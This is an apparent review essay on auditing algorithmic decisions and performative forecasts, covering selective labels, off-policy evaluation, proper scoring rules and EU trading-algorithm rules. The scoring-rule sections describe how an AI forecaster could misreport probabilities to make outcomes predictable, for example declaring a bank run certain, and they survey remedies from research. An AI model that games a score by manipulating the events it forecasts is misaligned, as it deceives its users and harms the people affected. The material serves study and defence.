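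Adding more information to a model can make a proxy more misleading. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again. But a model that includes neighbourhood will rate them as more likely to be arrested again. Such a model is better at predicting arrests than one that leaves neighbourhood out, but worse at predicting crime.

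They found the same pattern in synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which resemble the originals. One model predicted cost from 150 variables, including past spending and demographics. Another used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

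The best remedy is to measure the outcome that matters, at least for a sample. A health system could examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients and compare their health with their scores. Nobody can do this for unreported crime, so Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds for several proxies, such as re-arrest and missed court dates. Agreement between proxies is more reassuring when they have different flaws. Arrests and convictions both depend on where the police patrol, so they could agree even if both are wrong.

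### Reweighting past decisions

Suppose the outcome is sound and the auditor wants to know how a different policy would have performed. Estimating this from decisions made under the old policy is called off-policy evaluation, and a common method is inverse-probability weighting. For n past cases, the estimated value of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(Dᵢ | Xᵢ) / p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ,

where Xᵢ stands for the recorded facts of case i, Dᵢ for the decision and Yᵢ for the outcome. The denominator is the probability that the old policy would make that decision in such a case, and the numerator is the same probability under the new one. A case therefore counts for more if its decision was rare under the old policy and would be common under the new one.

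Suppose a lender had 10,000 low-scoring applicants and approved 2% of them by lottery. Of these 200 borrowers, 40 defaulted. Each repaid loan earned $100 and each default cost $500, so the 200 loans lost $4,000. To estimate what would happen if it approved everyone with a low score, the lender gives each approved applicant a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. The refused applicants get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never refuse them. The estimate is 50 × (−$4,000) / 10,000, a loss of $20 per applicant.

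Each borrower's outcome now represents 50 applicants, so one more default would add 50 to the projected total. The estimated default rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 14.5% to 25.5%. The lender breaks even at 16.7%, so the result is consistent with anything between a $13 profit and a $53 loss per applicant. If the lender had approved all 10,000 applicants and seen the same default rate, the interval would have run from 19.2% to 20.8%, a clear loss. The weighted interval is about seven times as wide (√50) because the lender observed outcomes for only 200 of the 10,000 applicants.

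Some analysts cap large weights to reduce this uncertainty, but capping introduces bias. With a maximum weight of ten, the 200 borrowers would represent only 2,000 applicants, and the estimated loss would fall from $20 to $4.

The calculation also depends on the lottery. If loan officers had instead picked the 200 because they seemed trustworthy in person, the other 9,800 might default at twice the rate. The formula would still give 20% and the same interval, which measures only the uncertainty from having few borrowers. To use the method without a lottery, an analyst has to assume unconfoundedness, which means that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

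### When similar cases are always treated alike

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that similar cases sometimes received different decisions. Software with a fixed cut-off prevents this. If the lender had refused every low-scoring applicant, p would be zero for approvals in that group, and there would be no outcomes to weight.

Human discretion can restore some overlap, since two judges may treat the same score differently. But variation among similar cases shrinks as the records explain more of the decisions, and when they explain less, the remaining variation is more likely to reflect something the judge saw and nobody wrote down. Auditors therefore learn most from variation whose source they know, such as which judge happened to be on duty.

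Discretion over decisions does not solve the problem of estimating the effect of the score itself. Raji and colleagues point out that a score is usually a fixed function of the facts about a case, so two people with the same facts get the same score. An auditor therefore cannot observe how someone with the same facts would have fared with a different score.

Suppose a lender sets interest rates by a prediction ŷ = 0.5x, where x measures an applicant's debts from 0 to 1. The true default rate is 0.3x + 0.4ŷ, because higher interest makes repayment harder. Since ŷ is always half of x, the default rate equals 0.5x. An analyst could fit the records equally well by assuming that debt alone produces a default rate of 0.5x. The two explanations give different default rates only if the lender changes its model. If every applicant got a prediction of zero, the default rate among those with the most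 debt would be 30% under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

### Separating a prediction from its inputs

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this ambiguity arises whenever predictions are a fixed function of the inputs. It also gives three conditions under which an analyst can recover the effect of a prediction. This effect is written E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] and is the average outcome if people with features x were given the prediction ŷ.

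One condition is random variation in the predictions, perhaps because the organisation adds noise to protect privacy. The old model must have had some chance of giving each person any prediction that the new model would give. This is the most dependable condition because it does not require the relationship between inputs and outcomes to have a particular shape. But organisations often have reasons not to randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say, for example, that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. A little noise was enough in their simulations, but the relationships they simulated were simple. In practice, noise of one percentage point would provide little evidence about the effect of raising someone's score by 30 points.

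Another possibility is that the deployed model is more complex than the process it predicts. If the lender had used ŷ = 0.5x², and debt directly affected defaults in a straight line, any curve in the default rate would have to come from the prediction. The proof requires the effect of the prediction to be linear and separate from that of the inputs. The analyst must also know that the direct relationship is the simpler one. This seems the least realistic condition for social data, because debt could easily have a curved effect of its own, which the analyst would then wrongly attribute to the prediction.

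The remaining condition is that predictions come in a few categories, such as high and low risk, while the direct effect of the inputs changes smoothly. This is often plausible because many systems show staff only a label. The method works like the threshold comparisons at Stanford and in Wisconsin and shares their limits. To extend the result to people far from a threshold, the analyst must assume that a label has the same effect on everyone.

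All three results assume that predictions do not change people's features, that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome, and that the organisation recorded the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the results on census data with simulated effects added, so their success there does not show how often the conditions hold in real institutions. In these tests, when none of the conditions held, including the prediction as an extra variable gave worse forecasts for a new model than leaving it out.

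### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When records are not enough to determine a single value, they may still narrow the range of possible values. In the bail example, six of the 60 released defendants missed court. If everyone had been released, the rate would be between 6%, if none of the 40 detained defendants missed court, and 46%, if all of them did. These bounds require no assumption about how the judge chose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues made the same best-case and worst-case assumptions about the disputed cases in Dane County.

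An auditor can narrow the range with a sensitivity analysis, which considers how much the missing cases could plausibly differ from the recorded ones. If the jailed defendants would have been k times as likely to miss court as those released, releasing everyone would give an overall rate of (6 + 4k)%. If the court would accept a rate of 20%, releasing everyone is acceptable as long as k is at most 3.5. The auditor cannot calculate k from the records, but people who know the court can argue about whether 3.5 is plausible more easily than about whether the data are "biased".

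Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used this approach on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They simulated future offending under different assumptions about how likely people arrested in heavily policed areas were to offend compared with others of the same age and record. A model without location predicted crime better than one with location if these people were less likely to offend, but the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

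Bounds can also settle which of two systems is better when the accuracy of each is unknown. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may mislead a regulator enforcing the EU AI Act, which requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, and fairness by how closely the groups' rates of favourable decisions match. For these measures, their test checks whether an existing algorithm could be efficient under any possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct one alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. A regulator could then object to the existing algorithm without knowing its true error rate. Applications to real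 data are still in preparation.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the most lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kinds of defendants whom stricter judges jail. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100, 11 of whom miss court. An analyst then uses a risk score to choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail hypothetically, and ten of those 20 had missed court. That leaves 70 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released, but only eight of them missed court. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because everyone in the comparison was actually released.

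This technique is called contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that researchers applied it to bail records and found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing recidivism. Contraction can test only policies stricter than the most lenient judge, and its comparison of the score with the strict judge is valid only if both judges saw similar defendants.

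De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement between experts instead. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes those cases would have turned out badly and fills in the missing outcomes. This may help train a model, but it is a poor basis for an audit of whether the experts are right. If every judge jailed a group of harmless people, the analyst would record them all as dangerous.

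### Estimating risk under each decision

Coston and colleagues applied a different remedy to records of more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. An ordinary model is trained on all the calls, so it may rate families as low-risk because investigations helped similar ones. Their model instead estimates E[Y(0) | X], the risk without an investigation, using only calls that staff did not investigate.

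Checking such a model raises the same problem again, since nobody knows how investigated families would have fared otherwise. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, which for the average risk without investigation is

(1/n) Σ { m(Xᵢ) + [(1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − p(Xᵢ))] × [Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)] }.

Here D is 1 if staff investigated, p is the estimated probability that they would, and m is the predicted risk without an investigation. The estimate starts with m for every family, then corrects it using the prediction errors for families staff did not investigate, weighted to represent all families. It gives the right answer in large samples if either p or m is correct. It still fails if staff acted on something missing from the records.

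The ordinary model looked better in the standard evaluation against recorded outcomes, but the alternative ranked and calibrated risk better according to the doubly robust estimates. In a simulation where Coston and colleagues knew the true outcomes, the standard evaluation also rated the worse model higher.

They also checked both models against the agency's later decisions. At the existing rate of investigation, about half of all calls, the ordinary model would have selected for investigation just over 50% of the cases in which the agency later removed a child from home, and the alternative would have selected 73%. Among investigated families, the AUC for predicting removal was 0.48 for the ordinary model, slightly worse than chance, and 0.62 for the alternative.

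These checks make the result more credible, but they show that it agrees with the judgments of social workers, who can be wrong about which children are in danger. The estimates also assume that the records include every factor that influenced both the staff's decisions and the outcome. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but they think it is reasonable because the data cover most of the information call screeners use. A caller's frightened voice, for example, may still affect a screener's decision without being recorded.

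### Risk estimates that outlast a policy

Records also go out of date when a policy changes. Suppose 20% of a group of defendants missed court before the court began sending text reminders, and 12% do now. A model trained on three years of records from before the change and one year from after it, with the same number of cases each year, predicts 18%. Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for estimates like this, which overstate today's risk because they rely on records from before a useful reform.

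Selective labels can prevent such an error from being corrected. If judges jail everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, the whole group goes to jail, and the court collects no new outcomes that would reveal the true rate of 12%. An auditor who checks calibration across all four years would find nothing wrong, since the average was 18%, but checking each year separately would reveal the drop.

As with hospital readmissions, the court could avoid the problem by estimating the risk separately with and without reminders, but only if its records show who received one. The court must also have used reminders long enough to see their results, so this approach cannot estimate the risk under a reform that has not begun.

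### What to record

Many of these difficulties arise because an organisation did not keep information it had. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that public datasets rarely include the predictions people received, without which nobody can estimate the predictions' effects. An audit of decisions about people needs at least the following for each case, linked to the eventual outcome.

| Record | How an auditor uses it |
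|---|---|
| The score and label, with the model version | Compares cases by what staff were told |
| The inputs as they stood at the time | Finds similar cases without using later corrections |
| When the score appeared and who opened it | Separates staff who ignored a score from staff who never saw it |
| The action taken, and when | Measures whether the score changed the decision |
| Any override, with the reason | Reveals what staff knew that the model did not |
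| The probability of each decision, if chance played a part | Supplies the weights for judging other policies |

Times matter because a cause has to come before its effect. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at 10:02 and first opened the alert at 10:15, the alert did not prompt the order. Reasons for overrides matter because they may include otherwise unrecorded facts that undermine a comparison of similar cases. If judges often write "family in court", the court can start collecting that information in every case.

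Records cannot show the effect of a decision that never varied, so the organisation should also vary some decisions on purpose. In the lending example, approving 10% of low-scoring applicants by lottery instead of 2% would produce 1,000 outcomes. If 20% still defaulted, the interval would run from about 17.5% to 22.5%, entirely above the break-even rate. At an average loss of $20 per loan, the extra 800 loans would cost the lender about $16,000. A court cannot reasonably jail people by lottery to measure the effects of jail, but it can randomise whether the judge sees the score, as Dane County did.

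## Forecasts of public events

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an election forecast that would still be right after voters had read it. Perdomo notes that Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. Some voters join the side that looks likely to win (a bandwagon effect), and others rally to the side that looks likely to lose (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and she gains half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 52% would be wrong, because she would get 53%, but a forecast of 54% would be exactly right. With an underdog effect of the same size, a forecast of 52% would give her 51%, and the accurate forecast would be about 51.3%.

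Simon showed that if the vote responds to a published forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast will match the result even after voters react to it. The accuracy of that forecast can hide its effect. Suppose a candidate would have won 52% of the vote without a forecast, but a pollster publishes 54% and the candidate wins 54%. The forecast added two points to the candidate's vote, yet comparing it with the result shows no error. Comparing cases on either side of a threshold can't reveal those two points either, because every voter can see the same forecast and the election has only one result. Forecasts of epidemics, prices and government policy raise the same difficulty.

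### Quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps someone make a better decision. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing decisions.

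One of their examples is a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit and a hurricane that strikes an unevacuated city costs 10. The governor should then evacuate whenever the chance of a strike exceeds 10%. Of the next 100 storms, 20 strike.

| | Selective forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| High forecasts | 100% for 16 storms, all of which strike | 50% for 40 storms, 20 of which strike |
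| Low forecasts | 5% for 84 storms, 4 of which strike | 0% for 60 storms, none of which strike |
| Average squared error | 0.038 | 0.100 |
| Evacuations | 16 | 40 |
| Strikes on an unevacuated city | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost | 56 | 40 |

The selective forecaster has a much better score, but the governor loses less by listening to the cautious one. If an evacuation cost 6 units, the governor would lose less by listening to the selective forecaster, with a total cost of 136 rather than 200. The value of a forecast therefore depends on who uses it as well as on the forecast itself. Meteorologists have long known that the forecast with the best score may not be the most useful. A workshop summary by the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2002), quotes a warning to that effect from 1952.

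A hurricane forecaster can measure a forecast's quality (how closely it matches what happens) separately from its value to the people who use it, because a governor's response to the forecast does not change the hurricane's path. Quality and value are harder to separate for a published election forecast, because readers' decisions can change the result the forecaster is trying to predict. Readers also disagree about which result would be better.

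### How a score can reward influence

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a number that depends on the forecast and what then happened. It is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the report and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and its expected value is

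(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. If the forecaster has no influence over the event, the second term is fixed, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. If publishing the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the event more predictable.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bill will pass, and some legislators like to be on the winning side. If the newspaper forecasts 80%, the bill has an 80% chance of passing, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. Forecasting 90% raises the true chance to 82%, and the expected score improves to 0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.154. No other forecast has a better expected score, even though this one overstates the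 bill's chances by eight points.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the problem is general. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's own belief about the event once the forecast is out. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case in which another report scores better than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

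Their bank-run example is more alarming than the bill. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The Brier score can then be calculated for any report.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
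|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are fixed points. A forecast of 10%, after which the bank probably survives, gets the same score as one of 90%, after which it probably fails. The best score goes to a system that forecasts a run with certainty, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

How much this matters depends on the forecaster's influence. When the event's probability changes linearly with the forecast, as with the bill, the best report's error equals the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%, unless the best report is 0% or 100%. For the bill, the error is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 points. A forecaster who moves the probability by only one point for every hundred points in the forecast would misreport by at most half a point. Most forecasters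 probably have less influence than that, though a central bank or a famous pollster may have more.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues design scoring rules under which the forecaster's best report is arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. These rules make the penalty for misreporting large compared with the reward for a more predictable event. They also prove that their bounds on the error cannot be made arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates. A rule that guaranteed a fixed point would still leave open which one the forecaster reports, and that is the question that matters to the bank.

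*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways an AI system might come to exploit a score in this way. It might search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models scored best. It might also learn from old data, where it had no influence, and carry its habits into a setting where it has influence. Selection could also favor this behavior in people. A newspaper that keeps its best-scoring pundits will tend to keep some whose exaggerations came true because readers believed them, even if no pundit intended this.

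A forecaster that only corrects its past errors instead tends towards a performatively stable forecast, which in this setting is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also end up at or near a fixed point. In the bank example, a forecaster that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. Neither forecaster chooses its forecasts for their effect on depositors, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

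### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed scoring a forecaster only on forecasts that nobody reads, so that it can't improve its score by influencing readers. A machine hides a few randomly chosen forecasts from everyone and later scores them against events. People read the rest, which earn no score. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if the forecast stayed hidden.

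A forecast of what would happen if it were not published may turn out false once people read it. A health agency might correctly calculate that a large outbreak would occur if it published no forecast, then publish that forecast and prompt measures that prevent the outbreak. This does no harm if readers understand what the forecast means, but they can't judge the agency by comparing its published forecasts with what happened.

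The method also needs many similar events. If the machine hides one forecast in 50, a system must make 5,000 forecasts to get 100 scores. That could work for hourly traffic forecasts, but not for presidential elections, which come once every few years. People may also react to a missing forecast. For example, depositors who expect a weekly report on their bank may panic when it doesn't appear.

An auditor can also use the hidden forecasts as a control group. If banks suffered runs in 2% of the weeks with a hidden forecast and 3% of those with a published one, publication would appear to have added one percentage point to the weekly risk of a run. The auditor could not learn this from the forecaster's own score, and would need a large number of bank-weeks to rule out chance.

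### Forecasts that depend on the response

In some cases no single forecast can come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from Covid-19. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen. But a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the government does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's projections take this form, giving future temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

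A conditional forecast avoids the problem only if it affects the outcome entirely through the response it names. A forecast conditional on government policy still changes its own outcome if it also frightens households into staying at home before the government acts. Boeken and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, knowing which factors influence which is not enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. They also mention that some Covid-19 forecasters took the simpler approach of forecasting only a short time ahead, before new health measures could make much difference. Such forecasts are easier to check but give hospitals less time to prepare.

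Conditional forecasts bring back the incentive problem in a new form, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to inflation. A government will choose whichever of two policies looks more likely to bring inflation down. The true chance of success is 50% under policy A and 25% under policy B. An honest forecaster leads the government to choose A and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% for A and is honest about B leads it to choose B and expects a score of 0.1875. The dishonest forecaster scores better because B's outcome is easier to predict, even though B is more likely to fail, and the false figure for A is never tested because A is not tried.

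Othman and Sandholm proved that if the government always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster. The government could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast might be tested. Hudson objects that few decision-makers could commit to taking a randomly chosen option if it were bad enough. The government could instead pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen policy turns out. This gives both of them the same interest but requires agreement on how to measure success, which is harder for a government to reach than for a firm that cares mainly about profit.

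Another solution, proposed by Boeken and colleagues, is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q. The score would include the (p − q)² term from the Brier score formula but not q(1 − q), so the forecaster would not be rewarded for making the event more predictable. An unbiased estimate needs more than one outcome. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes with the same probability under the same forecast, (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. Two distant but similar towns that receive the same epidemic forecast might supply such a pair, but a national election has only one outcome.

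### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against one another. With two forecasters, each gets its own score minus the other's. A more predictable policy improves both scores equally, so the improvement cancels and neither forecaster gains by steering the government towards it.

In the inflation example, suppose the government goes by the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each policy. If one forecaster falsely gives policy A a 20% chance while its rival honestly gives 50%, the government still chooses A. The dishonest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.34 against the rival's 0.25, and so loses by 0.09. Overstating policy B's chances also fails. A forecaster who gives B a 60% chance gets the government to choose it, but then expects a score of 0.31 against the rival's 0.19. The two also cannot safely agree to understate policy A's chances,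 because either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that, with at least two forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. In a toy environment, models trained to compete made more accurate forecasts and could unlearn manipulative behavior.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. It also requires the government to ignore the more pessimistic forecast for each policy, which a cautious minister might refuse to do. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters if the decision-maker has ordinary consistent preferences. With three or more, averaging can fail unless the forecasters can form coalitions. In all of these versions, forecasts for the policies the government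 does not choose may be inaccurate.

Competition also can't expose a mistake that all the forecasters share. If two forecasters sincerely believe that policy A has a 20% chance of success, the government chooses B. Both forecasters get a relative score of zero, and their error goes unnoticed. Competition is therefore most useful when forecasters have different sources of error.

### AI forecasters and their influence on people

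Language models from different companies may not differ enough to make independent errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models' forecasts reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

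Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Every forecaster is scored against the same outcomes, so two people who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information. He compares the models with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on these questions. The models are also old. The result is a good reason to test newer models for shared errors, but 0.77 probably overstates how much these three had in common.

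Spiro then looked for signs that language models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecast before November with its forecast the following February. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, as expected with more information. After he adjusted for this, a 50-point difference between a model's answer and the crowd's was associated with a shift of about 1.2 points towards the model, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points away from it to 3.7 points towards it.

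Spiro's study is weak evidence that AI forecasts have no influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro also obtained the models' answers in 2025, so those answers may differ from what ChatGPT would have told a forecaster in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since the crowd's Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better).

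AI forecasters have had mixed results in more recent comparisons. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better). Douven notes that an earlier study found such a group about as good as a panel of people who each answered once, without seeing one another's forecasts. A market is harder to match because traders keep responding to news and to each other. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which expert forecasters beat the leading models. Larger models and training on market data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Newer models may have narrowed it further since then.

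*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (August 2026), reports that one AI system has matched a benchmark set by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, while a separate evaluation still places the leading models below experts. The survey also describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. So people do use an AI's forecasts when they are shown them, regardless of what happened on Metaculus.

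An AI forecast may change a forecaster's mind without affecting the election or price it predicts. Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations do not yet establish that AI forecasts affect the events they predict. Some of these evaluations use historical markets, whose outcomes a new forecast cannot change, and results from at least one planned test on live events are not yet available. A forecaster that trades on its own predictions can also move prices directly, which is easier to measure. A forecasting site could test the influence on its users by showing an AI forecast on a random half of its questions and comparing how much the crowd's forecasts change in each half.

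### Forecasts delivered to some people only

Forecast publishers can often choose who receives a forecast, which allows them to run an ordinary randomised trial. Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of US citizens and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. Those who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls. Such an experiment isolates the poll's effect on how people say they will vote, which may be larger than its effect on how they vote weeks later, after seeing many other polls.

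Burlig and colleagues measured how a monsoon forecast changed farmers' decisions in India. Farmers there have to decide how much land to plant, and what to spend on seed and fertiliser, before they know when the monsoon will begin. The researchers randomly chose which of 250 villages would receive a forecast of its onset well in advance. They compared the forecast with each farmer's earlier expectation to determine whether it was good or bad news for that farmer. Farmers who got bad news planted less land and cut some of their spending, while those who got good news spent more.

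Without those earlier expectations, the trial could have missed much of the effect. Suppose half the farmers learn from a forecast that the rains will come later than they expected and cut their planting from four hectares to three, while the other half learn the opposite and increase theirs from four to five. The average stays at four hectares, the same as in villages without the forecast, although every farmer has changed plans. Similarly, the printed risk scores in Dane County changed bail in opposite directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

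Forecasts don't affect the monsoon, so auditing them is much easier than auditing election forecasts. Rainfall records show how accurate the monsoon forecast was, and the comparison between villages shows how it affected farming.

But a trial in 250 villages over one season tests the forecast against only one monsoon. If the forecast is right that year, farmers who trusted it will do well, and the trial will make it look more valuable than it would be over ten years in which it was sometimes wrong. Repeating the trial over several seasons would solve this, but adding villages wouldn't. A trial of this size also can't show what would happen if every farmer in the country received the forecast. If they all planted more of the same crop after a favorable forecast, its price would fall at harvest, and some of the gain would pass from farmers to the people who buy their food.

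## What trading rules require firms to test

A large order to buy a share tends to raise its price, so a trading firm's software can move the prices it is trying to predict. Regulators already require trading firms to guard against some of the effects their systems have on other people. The EU's detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. On 26 February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on how supervisors should apply RTS 6. RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reproduces the briefing in full.

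### Forecasts for human traders

RTS 6 covers algorithmic trading, in which a program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. According to the briefing, a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided no algorithm then executes the trade. RTS 6 also exempts an algorithm from testing if it decides what to buy or sell but people carry out the order.

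A forecast shown to a human trader can escape the tests that apply when a program acts on the same forecast. It is the nearest equivalent in finance to a sepsis alert or a bail score. There is a case for lighter rules, since a person trades more slowly and may notice an absurd order. But if a hundred traders sell because of one forecast, the price will fall much as it would if a hundred programs had sold. The exemption probably matters less than it used to, because ESMA now regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

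### Tests before release

Before a firm releases a trading algorithm or substantially changes one, RTS 6 requires it to have test methods which ensure that the algorithm

- does not behave in unintended ways;
- complies with the firm's own duties under RTS 6;
- complies with the rules and systems of the exchange;
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress.

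A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

Some of the required tests are ordinary software tests. In a conformance test, for example, the firm checks that its algorithm reads the exchange's data correctly and interacts as intended with the software that matches buyers to sellers.

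It is much harder to test whether an algorithm would contribute to disorder. RTS 6 doesn't specify how large or sudden a price move must be to count as disorderly. Firms must also run this test away from the live market, often by replaying recorded prices, which do not react to the algorithm's orders.

Suppose an algorithm sells 1,000 shares each time the price drops by another 10 cents, and each sale pushes the price down by 12 cents. The firm tests it on a recorded day when the price fell by 30 cents and then steadied. The algorithm sells three times and stops, so it passes. In the live market, each sale would lower the price enough to trigger the next, and the selling would continue until something else stopped it. A simulator with simulated traders who respond to orders could reveal the problem, but only if the firm has guessed their responses well.

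### Controls on a live algorithm

Before releasing an algorithm, firms must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses. The Commission expects these limits to be cautious and wants staff to watch a new algorithm more closely. A small pilot is a good way to find bugs but a poor way to learn how an algorithm affects the market, because trading 100 shares at a time may not move the price, while trading 100,000 might.

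Every order must then pass automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. A price collar blocks orders priced outside a set range, and other limits cap the value and size of orders and the number of messages a firm can send. An execution throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until an employee turns it back on. In the example above, a throttle would stop the runaway selling even though the replay had missed the fault.

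While the firm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm for signs of disorder, with alerts that appear within five seconds of an event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". This cannot reverse completed trades. If a firm has placed most of the offers to buy a thinly traded share, withdrawing them all could also move the price sharply, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder.

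Separate software monitors trading for market manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead others about demand. It must produce alerts by the next trading day. The firm must review it every year, and part of that review is an accuracy audit of how well the software avoids false alarms and missed cases.

### The yearly assessment

Once a year the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and overall compliance. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies the report identifies.

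The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest volume of trading, that the firm reached in the previous six months. If a firm's busiest day involved 3 million messages, its systems must handle 6 million. These tests measure whether the firm's computers can handle the load, not how the market would respond to that much trading.

| Duty under RTS 6 | Main concern | Evidence it produces |
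|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | Working software | Orders and data pass correctly between firm and exchange |
| Stress tests | Working software | Systems cope with twice the recent peak |
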